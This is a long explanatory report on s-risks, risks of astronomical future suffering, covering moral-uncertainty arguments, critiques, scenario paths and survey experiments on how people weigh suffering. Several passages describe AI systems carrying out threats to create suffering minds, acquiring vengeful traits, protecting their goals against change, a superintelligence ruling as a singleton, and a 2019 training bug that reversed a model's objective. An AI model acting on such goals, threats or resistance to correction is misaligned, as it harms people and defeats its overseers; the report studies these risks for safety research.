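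For example, suppose a person gives the total view a 1% chance of being right and otherwise believes that creating happy people has no value. They can either secure a future with a million units of happiness or provide 1,000 units to people alive today. The first option has an expected moral value of 1% of a million, or 10,000, which is ten times that of the second. If they maximize expected moral value, they will choose the first option because of a view they almost entirely reject.

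Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, replies that the stakes grow without limit both on the total view and on asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose survival would bring a million units of happiness and 100,000 of suffering. The total view values this at +900,000, and a view that counts only suffering values it at −100,000. Someone who gives the first view a 10% chance and the second 90% gets an expected value of 90,000 − 90,000 = 0. With those probabilities, survival has positive expected value only if the future contains less suffering than in this example.

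The total view also favours preventing suffering. In the first case of the worked example, which gives equal weights, this view already ranks reducing s-risks far ahead of survival. Moral uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for reducing s-risks most clearly when the worst futures are very bad, and strengthens it less when they are only moderately bad.

Philosophers also dispute how likely suffering-focused views are to be true. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* responds to the suggestion that no philosophers support such views by naming several who have held something close to them. These examples show that the views are not merely eccentric, but they don't establish how much credence the views deserve.

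### Is an s-risk a million times worse?

In an online discussion of Daniel's talk, one reader made the much bolder claim that everyone should focus on s-risks, because an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Another participant agreed that this would follow if the million were right. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those guesses, an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times worse than extinction for work on the two to be equally valuable.

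He doubted the million partly because of how people arrive at such figures. Suppose someone gives equal chances to two moral views, one on which a universe of torment is a million times worse than extinction and one on which the two are equally bad. If extinction counts as 1 on both views, torment averages about 500,000. If torment counts as 1 on both views instead, extinction averages about 0.5, so torment is only about twice as bad. The results differ only because the unit changed. The calculations for moral uncertainty have the same weakness, because they assume that a unit on one moral view is worth as much as a unit on another.

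The participants also disagreed about whether suffering is easier to produce than happiness. Pain requires only a certain state of mind, whereas much of what people value, such as friendship or achievement, depends on the outside world. One participant countered that the difficulty of producing pleasure might be temporary. An animal that could trigger its own pleasure at will would stop looking for food, so evolution has made pleasure hard to obtain by shortcuts. Animals don't want to trigger their own pain, so there was no similar selection pressure against shortcuts to pain. Someone with full control over a digital mind might be able to make its pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

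If so, the best futures could be roughly as good as the worst are bad, and the figure of a million would be hard to defend if happiness and suffering are weighted equally. In the discussion, some people who worked on s-risks similarly endorsed putting s-risks first only for those who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness.

### Neglectedness

Another argument is that a newcomer may achieve more in s-risk work than in a crowded field, because few people work on s-risks and the easiest problems are probably still unsolved. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, estimates in its profile of the subject that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The profile is undated, but it recommends Baumann's 2022 book, so the current version dates from 2022 or later. There doesn't seem to be a newer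 public count.

Suppose that each doubling of a field reduces its risk by the same amount, and that 5,000 people work on extinction risk (an invented figure). Adding one person to the 50 who work on s-risks would enlarge that field by 2%, while adding one to the extinction field would enlarge it by 0.02%. If the two problems were equally important and equally easy to work on, the person who joined the s-risk field would do about 100 times as much good.

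They may not be equal, however, and a field can be small because there is little useful work to do in it. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is part of its reason for concentrating on extinction. It also knows of fewer promising opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top priorities, but adds that it is hard to know because so few people have studied the subject.

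Althaus and Gloor explain the neglect differently. People tend to overestimate the chance of good events and avoid thinking about horrible ones. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, because it protects one's own life and family, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be strange, distant beings that arouse little sympathy. This explanation is plausible, so the field's small size isn't strong evidence that the cause is bad. It isn't evidence of easy opportunities either, since most of the work that 80,000 Hours describes is still research or recruiting more researchers. The count also leaves out people in AI safety whose work happens to reduce s-risks, so the problem is probably somewhat less neglected than the count suggests.

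### Risks imposed on others

All the arguments so far rely on adding up gains and losses across everyone. Knutsson (2025), a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, begins instead with what makes it wrong to expose somebody to a risk. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* gives the example of a driver who speeds to hospital with a badly injured passenger. The speeding slightly endangers pedestrians, but it seems justified if it is likely to spare the passenger chronic pain. Driving the same way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense does not seem justified.

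The second driver provides what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks risking extreme suffering for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify. It is harder still if the person at risk hasn't consented, if someone else would receive the benefit, or if the decision-maker stands to gain from it.

An attempt to fill space with happy beings could have all of these features. Future beings can't consent, and the extra happiness would be a pure benefit. That happiness would also probably go to different individuals from those who would suffer if the future went terribly, because the two futures would have different histories and different beings would be born in each. The victims in the bad future would never have had a chance of the happiness for which the gamble was taken.

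Knutsson concludes that people should generally take measures against extinction only if they also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. He doubts that happiness has any positive value in itself, but he doesn't rely on that doubt to reach this conclusion.

Someone who values future happiness can accept part of this. Preventing extinction does more than provide a pure benefit, because it also saves people alive today from a violent or painful death. Knutsson agrees that those deaths matter and would treat them like the deaths in any other mass disaster. Stopping a deadly pandemic therefore looks much more like the drive to hospital than the drive for pleasure.

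The condition that a measure must not increase the risk can rule out measures that only help humanity survive, such as disaster shelters, because they can make an s-risk more likely. But a measure that also slightly improved the future could satisfy it. In the worked example, a measure that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would only have to cut the chance of the bad future after survival from 5% to about 4.94%. People who want a large, happy future could therefore meet Knutsson's condition by combining work on survival with work on improving the future.

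They might also object that the point about different individuals applies to almost any large decision. A new railway changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and some of those people will have terrible lives. Knutsson can reply that he is describing a hurdle rather than a prohibition, and that a railway could do far less harm than settling the galaxy. But he doesn't say how high the hurdle is, which is the main thing someone who values future happiness needs to know.

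They disagree most deeply about how much would be lost in extinction. Knutsson considers a lifeless planet unproblematic. Someone who thinks the absence of billions of happy lives is a tragedy sees a far greater loss, and might think that avoiding it meets the standard.

### The charge of wanting to destroy the world

If survival can have negative value, it might seem that people should bring about extinction. Critics have long used this conclusion against negative utilitarianism, which in its strict form requires only that we minimise suffering. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. The objection is that if someone could kill every sentient being painlessly, strict negative utilitarianism seems to imply that doing so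 would be right. Since it would plainly be wrong, the theory must be false.

One reply is that most suffering-focused views are not strict negative utilitarianism. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding describe views that combine a strong duty to reduce suffering with rights to life and autonomy, and others that emphasise virtues such as compassion. Some hold that death is bad for the person who dies, or that destroying things is bad in itself. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain.

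This reply works for views that include such limits. It also helps with a related objection by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that we should create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. A view that gives priority only to severe suffering allows us to create the happy world. But neither answer helps someone who accepts the strict theory.

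Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would also approve of killing everyone painlessly if happier beings replaced them. It could do so even if the replacement increased suffering, as long as happiness increased by more. He concludes that the objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. That seems right, but the objection could equally be a reason to reject both theories.

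In practice, attempts at destruction would probably also be disastrous by a negative utilitarian's own standards. Wild animals could survive in greater numbers, life capable of suffering could evolve again, and an AI that killed everyone might create far more suffering beyond Earth. These possibilities make it unlikely that anyone will face the choice in the objection, but they don't show that the theory would give the right answer if someone did.

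### Cooperation between value systems

People with different values also have reasons to work together. Althaus and Gloor ask those who care most about s-risks to complement efforts to ensure humanity's survival by dealing with what could go wrong, rather than fight those efforts. They think that other people's hopes for a long and flourishing future are often legitimate, and that both sides will achieve more through compromise.

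The worked example shows how a bargain could help both groups. In the case where the bad future holds 1,000 units of suffering, one group might weigh happiness and suffering equally while another gives suffering three times the weight. The second group would then count a one-point increase in the chance of survival as a loss of about 0.5. A joint programme that adds this point of survival and also cuts the chance of the bad future from 5% to 4% is worth about 8.6 to the first group and 23.7 to the second. Both should therefore prefer the programme to doing nothing, even though they disagree about whether the added survival is good.

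Such a bargain depends on finding measures that reduce s-risks. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* makes a similar case for common ground, provided the work is targeted and doesn't aim at extinction. Knutsson suggests preventing major wars, improving political institutions and building AI safeguards that also guard against s-risks. He also proposes helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, since this would relieve suffering now and might make future aggression less rewarding.

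Even a strict negative utilitarian has strong reasons to cooperate with other people rather than attack their projects, because attacks would discredit the cause and invite retaliation. But those reasons hold only if other people can help or resist. Someone who could end the world unopposed would not need to bargain, so a suffering-focused view that forbids destruction even then must include some other moral limit, such as a right not to be killed.

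## Scenario studies of how such suffering could arise

Someone persuaded by these moral arguments still needs to know how an s-risk could arise before deciding what to do. Nobody has ever seen one, so researchers write scenarios in which a chain of causes ends in astronomical suffering. They ask what each step requires and look for conditions that many scenarios share. Changing one of those conditions could help even if every scenario is wrong in its details.

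A scenario can show that no step in a path contradicts another step or anything known about the world, but it can't show how likely the path is. If a path has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has about a 3% chance, though a vivid description can make it feel much more likely.

Baumann calls the examples in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) "informed guesses". He describes many of them briefly because people tend to treat examples they can easily picture as typical. He also thinks the list might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, just as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

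The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the chance of some s-risk may be worth worrying about even if each scenario anyone can describe is highly unlikely. As an invented example, 30 independent paths with a 0.1% chance each would give about a 3% chance that at least one happens. But the total is limited if the paths share a condition. If they all require people to settle space on a large scale, and that has only a 1% chance, the total can't exceed 1%, however many such paths are added.

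Baumann divides s-risks into three types by the source of the suffering. In incidental s-risks, it is a by-product of pursuing some other aim; in agential s-risks, someone inflicts it on purpose; and in natural s-risks, it arises without any powerful agent.

### Digital workers and simulated worlds

The most discussed incidental path starts with software that does useful work:

1. Developers learn to build digital minds that can feel.
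2. Some of these minds suffer, because suffering helps them do their jobs or comes along with something that does.
3. Their owners copy them in enormous numbers.
4. Nobody in charge checks whether they suffer, or somebody checks and decides that a remedy would cost too much.
5. The arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can end it.

The second step rests on an analogy with animals. Evolution uses pain to guide behaviour, so Baumann suggests that artificial learners might also learn more efficiently from negative signals. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add a reason why such workers might feel little joy to offset the pain. They cite a psychological theory on which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up resources such as skills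 and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks might have no use for workers who built up such resources.

This may be avoidable. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which always feel good and respond to changes in how good they feel. DiGiovanni thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default. If it is expensive, a lot depends on how much the owners care.

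Even an AI that cared about suffering might allow it to save time. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally would count a year's delay as a loss of about 3 × 10^21 lives. If it needed that year to design robots that didn't suffer, and it gave happiness and suffering equal weight, it might well send robots that suffered rather than wait.

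Such suffering could also arise in simulations. A civilisation could simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn what aliens might be like. DiGiovanni points out that more detailed simulations would give better forecasts but also be more likely to contain creatures that feel. Removing their suffering might make the results less accurate. If simulated animals can suffer as real ones do, one faithful simulation of Earth's history would contain about as much suffering as Earth's entire past, and a few thousand would easily meet the early definition of an s-risk.

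People might also run simulations for fun. A player in a modern computer game may kill thousands of characters without harming anyone, because the characters feel nothing, but Sotala and Gloor imagine future games whose characters can feel. Baumann classes this case as an incidental s-risk, although it would seem agential if the player enjoyed the characters' pain for its own sake.

### Could a program suffer?

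All of this assumes that software can have experiences. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience of any kind, from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Suffering requires sentience, so a mind that saw colours but had no feelings about anything would be conscious but arguably unable to suffer.

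Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Substrate neutrality is the view that things can be conscious whatever they are made of. Biological essentialists think only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs particular proteins or a metabolism. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards substrate neutrality and treat AI suffering as a possibility. They think current AI systems are probably not conscious, but add that no reliable test exists.

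If some programs can suffer, the risk of creating suffering by accident depends partly on how complex a program must be to suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of them unintentionally. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, fewer programs capable of it would arise by accident.

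Fernandez and colleagues divide the future into four cases, according to whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. In their qualitative judgement, the worst case is the one in which AI is conscious and society believes it isn't, which is the fourth step of the path above. The next worst is the reverse mistake, partly because protecting machines that feel nothing could leave people and animals worse off. They also suggest that people might neglect digital minds because they discount the minds' welfare twice, once because the minds don't exist yet and again because nobody knows whether they can.

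They mainly recommend against building conscious AI on purpose. Following this advice would stop a project that aimed to create machines that feel, but it would do less about a company that wanted efficient AI workers and made them conscious by accident. They also recommend work on tests for consciousness and provisional legal protections, which seem more relevant to that case.

The scenarios have since appeared in teaching material on AI safety. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook in progress, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe trillions of artificial minds working under terrible conditions and simulations that accidentally contain millions of suffering beings. They do so in a short optional note and concede that the scenarios "may seem science-fictional". The note draws on earlier writing about s-risks and adds no evidence that any AI system can suffer.

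### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor's paper brought the argument about AI and s-risks into an academic journal, although part of it reprints a 2016 essay by Gloor. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could prevent some s-risks and cause others.

Competition that nobody can stop could lead to terrible outcomes that nobody wants. Suppose most workers are uploaded human minds, and anxious ones turn out to be more productive than happy ones. A firm that treated its workers kindly would lose business to one that didn't, so even kind owners would feel pressure to change. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on kindness and profit happening to coincide. A superintelligence with the right values could forbid such arrangements if it became a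 "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

The same power would be dangerous with the wrong values, because nobody could interfere. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause suffering. It could build workers that suffer. It could run simulations of conscious beings and mistreat or destroy them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Or it could get human values mostly right but with a flaw that ruins the result, a "flawed realization".

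Giving an AI a flawed version of human values can be worse than failing to give it human values at all. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no particular interest in minds, whereas one that values minds but misunderstands happiness might fill the universe with miserable ones. An AI that gave too much weight to past values might also rank propriety above pain relief, as some people in Victorian London did when they opposed anaesthesia in childbirth for fear that it would cause improper dreams.

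DiGiovanni cites a real case from 2019. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. This was a small, harmless example of the kind of reversal that Yudkowsky worried about.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three levels of bad outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a minority suffers horribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all past suffering on Earth. In a net suffering outcome, at some moment more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational outcome, the same is true when everyone who will ever live is counted. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept either of the first two if it led to a larger happy population later, but would always want to avoid the third. Most of the paths in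 the paper could lead to any of these levels, so knowing the path isn't enough to tell how much people with different moral views should worry about it.

### Threats and cruelty

Agential s-risks don't require anyone to enjoy suffering. An AI might create it to put pressure on an opponent:

1. Two powerful AI systems want the same resources, and one of them cares about preventing suffering.
2. The other threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless it gets its way.
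3. The first refuses, because it thinks the threat is a bluff or wants to discourage further threats.
4. The second carries out the threat.

A threat works only if the target believes it, so an AI might bind itself in advance to carry it out. It would then do so even when this seems irrational because it harms the target and gains the threatener nothing. Suppose the target would lose 20 units of value by giving in and 100 if the threatened suffering occurred. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the threat is real, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it will refuse. If the threatener has in fact bound itself, it will then cause the suffering, which neither side wanted. DiGiovanni argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the known causes of war between rational humans would also apply to rational machines. Two AI systems might also have incompatible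 but reasonable ideas of a fair bargain.

Deliberate cruelty could also cause such suffering. People with sadistic traits sometimes seek power, and Baumann cites twentieth-century dictators as a precedent for the harm they can do. Advanced AI could make such a ruler far harder to remove, since it could enforce orders without human soldiers and keep enforcing them after the ruler died. The motive might also be revenge. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and Sotala and Gloor imagine a regime that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to punish them.

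Cruelty on this scale might not require a dictator. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI whose creators tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If only one person in 100,000 used this freedom to torment others, a population of eight billion would mean 80,000 planets or galaxies where this happened.

AI systems could also acquire cruel motives themselves. DiGiovanni suggests that training might favour a tendency to retaliate, as evolution did in humans, or that a model might copy vengeful behaviour from human writing. Unusually for such scenarios, researchers can already study the early steps. The Center on Long-Term Risk has recently run experiments on how language models pick up malevolent traits, although a chatbot with such traits is still very far from having the power to create an s-risk.

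### Wild animals on other planets

Wild animals make up most of the sentient beings on Earth, and many suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predators. Space settlement could repeat this elsewhere, for instance on the terraformed planets in Tomasik's essay, which people would make habitable and stock with animals. The path looks like this:

1. Settlers introduce life to a lifeless planet, or send microbes to many planets in the hope that complex life will evolve.
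2. Sentient animals live there under the same pressures as on Earth.
3. Nobody helps them.
4. The same thing happens on a great many planets.

The third step needs little explanation, because people rarely help wild animals now. DiGiovanni lists several reasons this might continue. Future people might not care, might prefer to spend resources on their own civilisation or to leave nature alone, or might fear that intervening would make things worse. That fear might fade as forecasting improved, but a preference for untouched nature could last indefinitely.

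The fourth step determines whether this is an s-risk. One planet with an animal history like Earth's would only about double the historical total of suffering, possibly over hundreds of millions of years, but thousands of such planets would vastly exceed it.

In Baumann's scheme, this path is incidental, because human settlers cause the suffering while pursuing another aim. A natural s-risk would involve animals evolving on many planets, or wildlife spreading through space, without any help. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other types, because there is no sign that life is common in the universe and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni is less reassured, since the absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't rule out animals elsewhere, and billions of planets in our galaxy might be able to support life.

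If alien animals are already suffering, "risk" is an awkward word, but Baumann uses it to mean the danger that people could help them and won't. Settling space would make help possible, but it would also give people the means to cause the other two types of s-risk. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it is safer to encourage any civilisation that settles space anyway to help the animals it finds.

### War between colonies

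In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Phil Torres argued against settling space because it would probably leave civilisations in constant fear of one another, if not actually fighting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the article, explains that peace requires a Leviathan, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for institutions strong enough to stop people from attacking each other. According to the post, nobody could build one that covered distant star systems, so people who settle space can't rule out a catastrophic war.

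Torres gives several reasons for the second step. Isolated colonies might evolve into separate species that didn't understand one another, and the distances between them would make common institutions extremely hard to maintain. Weapons might also become so destructive that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred attacks. Torres adds that nothing guarantees colonies will be democratic or trade with each other, which some scholars credit with preventing wars between countries on Earth that have no common ruler.

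Torres concludes that people should delay settling space for as long as possible. This reverses Bostrom's reasoning about the losses from delay and leads Torres to reject maxipok as a reason to settle space and to favour maximin instead.

A war that killed everyone quickly, however, would mainly be an extinction risk. Torres (2018) concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A war would become an s-risk if huge populations fought for a very long time, or if one side tormented prisoners or digital minds.

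*Thomas Hobbes in Space* replies that isolation may reduce conflict. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and few people would care what a colony 200 light years away was doing. The post also calls for clearer standards on how plausible a disaster must be before it should influence decisions, because without them almost any activity could seem too dangerous.

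Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, agrees that discussions of humanity's future in space should include s-risks, but rejects Torres's account of war in space. Cirkovic argues that attackers would have to cross enormous distances, while defenders could concentrate their forces and destroy anything worth stealing, and that billions of undefended stars would be easier to exploit. He also considers fear of a galaxy-destroying weapon hardly realistic, because he calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Sun-like stars would release.

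These objections are strong against the prediction of a war for resources but weaker against that of a war of ideas. Torres gives the example of a colony determined to end all suffering by killing everything that suffers, which would have a reason to attack even distant neighbours. Cirkovic thinks such wars would be rare because ideas are easier to spread by radio, and expects our descendants to become much less aggressive once they no longer evolve by natural selection. But the threats between AI systems described above come from bargaining, so a decline in aggression wouldn't eliminate them.

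Neither reply considers that a colony too far away to attack would also be too far away to rescue. In a passage that Cirkovic quotes, Torres suggests that with so many future beings, someone would run simulations full of agony. Cirkovic objects that this ignores the good simulations. Counting those would change the net balance of good and bad experiences, but not the total amount of suffering.

Cirkovic's most general objection is that human descendants would become just as diverse on Earth, where enemies could reach each other far more easily. If diversity inevitably leads to war, Torres's argument would support suppressing diversity everywhere, which Cirkovic finds repugnant and likely to cause great suffering. Staying on Earth would also leave the galaxy to any alien species that wanted it, which might be crueller than humans.

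### Shared conditions and possible remedies

The paths differ in their details, but they need similar things.

| Path | What makes the suffering possible | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Digital work and simulations | Minds that can suffer and are cheap to copy | Owners don't know, don't care or won't pay for a remedy |
| Threats between AI systems | The ability to create suffering minds on demand | No authority can restrain both sides |
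| A cruel regime | AI that enforces a ruler's orders | Nobody can remove the ruler |
| Wildlife on other planets | The ability to spread life through space | People see the suffering as natural, or can't reach it |

All four need advanced technology, and most also need weak concern for the victims, conflict or lock-in. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) has a similar list, including advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent disaster, poor security and law enforcement, and polarised or divergent values. Some factors make others worse. Conflict, for example, can increase hatred and help cruel leaders gain power.

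Lock-in is especially important because it might let people today influence the distant future. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a while. But if the world could soon enter one of two very long-lasting states, and one is much more likely to lead to an s-risk, people only need to predict which actions lead to the better state. An AI powerful enough to protect its goals could create such a state, since almost any change to those goals would look like a mistake when judged by the current ones. Knowing which state is safer may still be very hard.

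Some proposed measures target a single path to such suffering. Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to help AI systems reach agreements and avoid carrying out threats. One proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", a strong dislike of something harmless, so that an opponent will threaten to bring that about instead of threatening to cause suffering. A surrogate goal has to persuade an opponent, unlike Yudkowsky's decoy, which was mainly meant to make an accidental reversal harmless. DiGiovanni also suggests that AI companies coordinate with one another so that they don't rush past safety work, and strengthen their security so that malevolent people can't seize their systems.

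Sotala and Gloor propose a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. In a world with several powerful AI systems, a fallback goal of reducing suffering would give the other systems a reason to threaten to create it.

General work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has mixed effects. Sotala and Gloor recommend it because most people don't want astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni agrees that it could prevent an uncontrolled AI from causing an s-risk, but doubts that on balance it reliably reduces s-risks, because people who control an AI might still neglect digital minds, an aligned AI would obey a cruel owner, and partial success could make flawed realization more likely.

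Broader measures include political reforms that encourage compromise, opposition to punishment for its own sake, and efforts to persuade people to care about more kinds of beings. These could help block several paths to immense suffering, including ones nobody has thought of, but they can also backfire. People who learn to value wild animals or digital minds might want to create more of them, some with miserable lives. Another option is to build up research and a norm against risking immense suffering, so that future people are better prepared to deal with s-risks when they know more.

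### Reasons for doubt

If biological essentialists are right, digital workers and simulated animals would feel nothing, which would remove a large part of the case for concern. Threats to torment them would also have no force once both sides knew this. Wildlife could still suffer on other planets, and people could still be treated cruelly, but living bodies need food and space and can't be copied in seconds. Suffering would therefore take far longer to reach an astronomical scale, and people would have more time to stop it. Since no test can currently show whether digital minds can suffer, someone who thinks it unlikely should reduce their concern about the scenarios that depend on it in proportion, though perhaps not to zero.

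A second doubt is that rich and capable societies may choose to avoid cruelty. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale would probably also be able to make its inhabitants' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that being able to do this doesn't guarantee that anyone will, and that many things have to go right for a society to flourish, so a single failure can spoil it. They also cite evidence that bad experiences affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. As counterevidence, they mention a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. But people can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer, and Sotala and Gloor leave open how to interpret the finding.

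Carl Shulman makes another optimistic argument. He considers what would happen if advanced civilisations used some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as suffering, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than suffering. This makes a future of net suffering less likely, but someone making threats could use the same technology to create suffering efficiently, so the total amount of suffering could still be astronomical.

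Ben West, another optimist whom Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks people are usually "not evil, just lazy". They tolerate factory farming because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would abandon it if cell-grown meat became cheaper. If digital minds that enjoy their work are as productive as ones that suffer, laziness would do little harm. West accepts that seeking efficiency could also lead to suffering, for instance in games with sentient characters. His argument also offers little reassurance about threats, because there the suffering itself puts pressure on the target. An easier substitute would work only if the target had already arranged to care about something harmless instead.

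## Surveys, experiments and probability estimates

Nobody knows how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering or how likely an s-risk is, though both questions have come up repeatedly in this report. Psychologists have measured what ordinary people think about the first. The evidence on the second is a survey of specialists about digital minds, which many of the paths to s-risks depend on, and a handful of guesses about s-risks as a whole.

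### How much happiness people want

The main experiments come from Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*. They asked 474 Americans in an online survey to imagine a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some of these people constantly feel as if they are falling in love, and the rest constantly feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants said about 76% of people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. In another version, everyone has the same mixture of the two feelings, and participants said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

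Torture may be more intense than falling in love. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but thinks torture feels three times as intense, would require three happy people for every unhappy one. That answer therefore doesn't establish an exchange rate of 3 between happiness and suffering.

The researchers therefore gave another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. On this scale −1 and +1 are very mild feelings. The average percentages of happy people required were:

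| | Mild suffering | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild happiness** | 65% | 82% |
| **Extreme happiness** | 62% | 72% |

Participants wanted a higher percentage of happy people when the suffering was worse, but they clearly weren't adding up units on the scale. Someone who did would want about 99% of people to be happy if the happiness was at +1 and the suffering at −100, and would settle for about 1% if the happiness was at +100 and the suffering at −1. Participants said 82% and 62%, so the percentages from these studies can't serve directly as exchange rates in a calculation.

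A third experiment, with 278 people, dealt with intensity more directly. The researchers described mild feelings and explained that, for the people in the imagined world, an hour of the good feeling followed by an hour of the bad one would be neutral. Participants still wanted about 61% happiness on average, or roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed the two more or less equally.

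This is the best evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight, but it concerns mild feelings, and s-risks involve extreme ones. The difference between the experiments could matter a lot, because in the earlier example with 1,000 units of suffering in the bad future, humanity's survival stopped adding value at a weight of about 2. Survival would therefore still add value at a weight of 1.5, but not at 3.

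The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding a person to a world. In one experiment, 157 people thought that one extremely happy newcomer would improve a world of a million neutral people about as much as one extremely unhappy newcomer would worsen it. Another 369 people gave similarly balanced answers for an empty world and for one with ten billion inhabitants. These results make it harder to cite the first experiments in support of suffering-focused ethics, since most s-risks involve creating new beings.

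An experiment on population size is more favourable to them. In it, 789 people chose between pairs of civilisations, one ten times larger than the other. When the inhabitants were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and this preference grew stronger as the populations rose from thousands to billions. When the inhabitants were happy, the preference for the larger civilisation weakened and then reversed, so that on average people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. The median answer for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation was 100, when 0 would seem the obvious choice, so some participants may not have understood the question as intended.

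In other experiments in the series, people even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they paid more attention to the total. These are first reactions from people who have mostly never thought about such questions. They show that giving suffering extra weight is a common intuition, not one confined to philosophers, but they can't show how much weight is right.

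People may also be much stricter about what they would do themselves. Caviola and colleagues cite a pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, who asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. The least anyone would accept was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said no number would be enough. A sample this small is very weak evidence, but the answers resemble Knutsson's view that it is especially hard to justify making one person suffer for another's pleasure.

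### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The researchers then tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank these in that order, from best to worst, but the experiment tests which gap they find larger. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will say the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead, while someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future will say the gap between 80% and 100%, because humanity could recover from the smaller disaster. The researchers describe this second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

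They gave five versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
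| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

So most people don't share the view, common among those who work on existential risk, that the lost future is the worst part of extinction. They are more likely to accept it when the deaths are less vivid or when they are prompted to think about the future, and most accept it if the future would be wonderful. Among Oxford students, 37% accepted it in the basic question and 77% in the version with the wonderful future.

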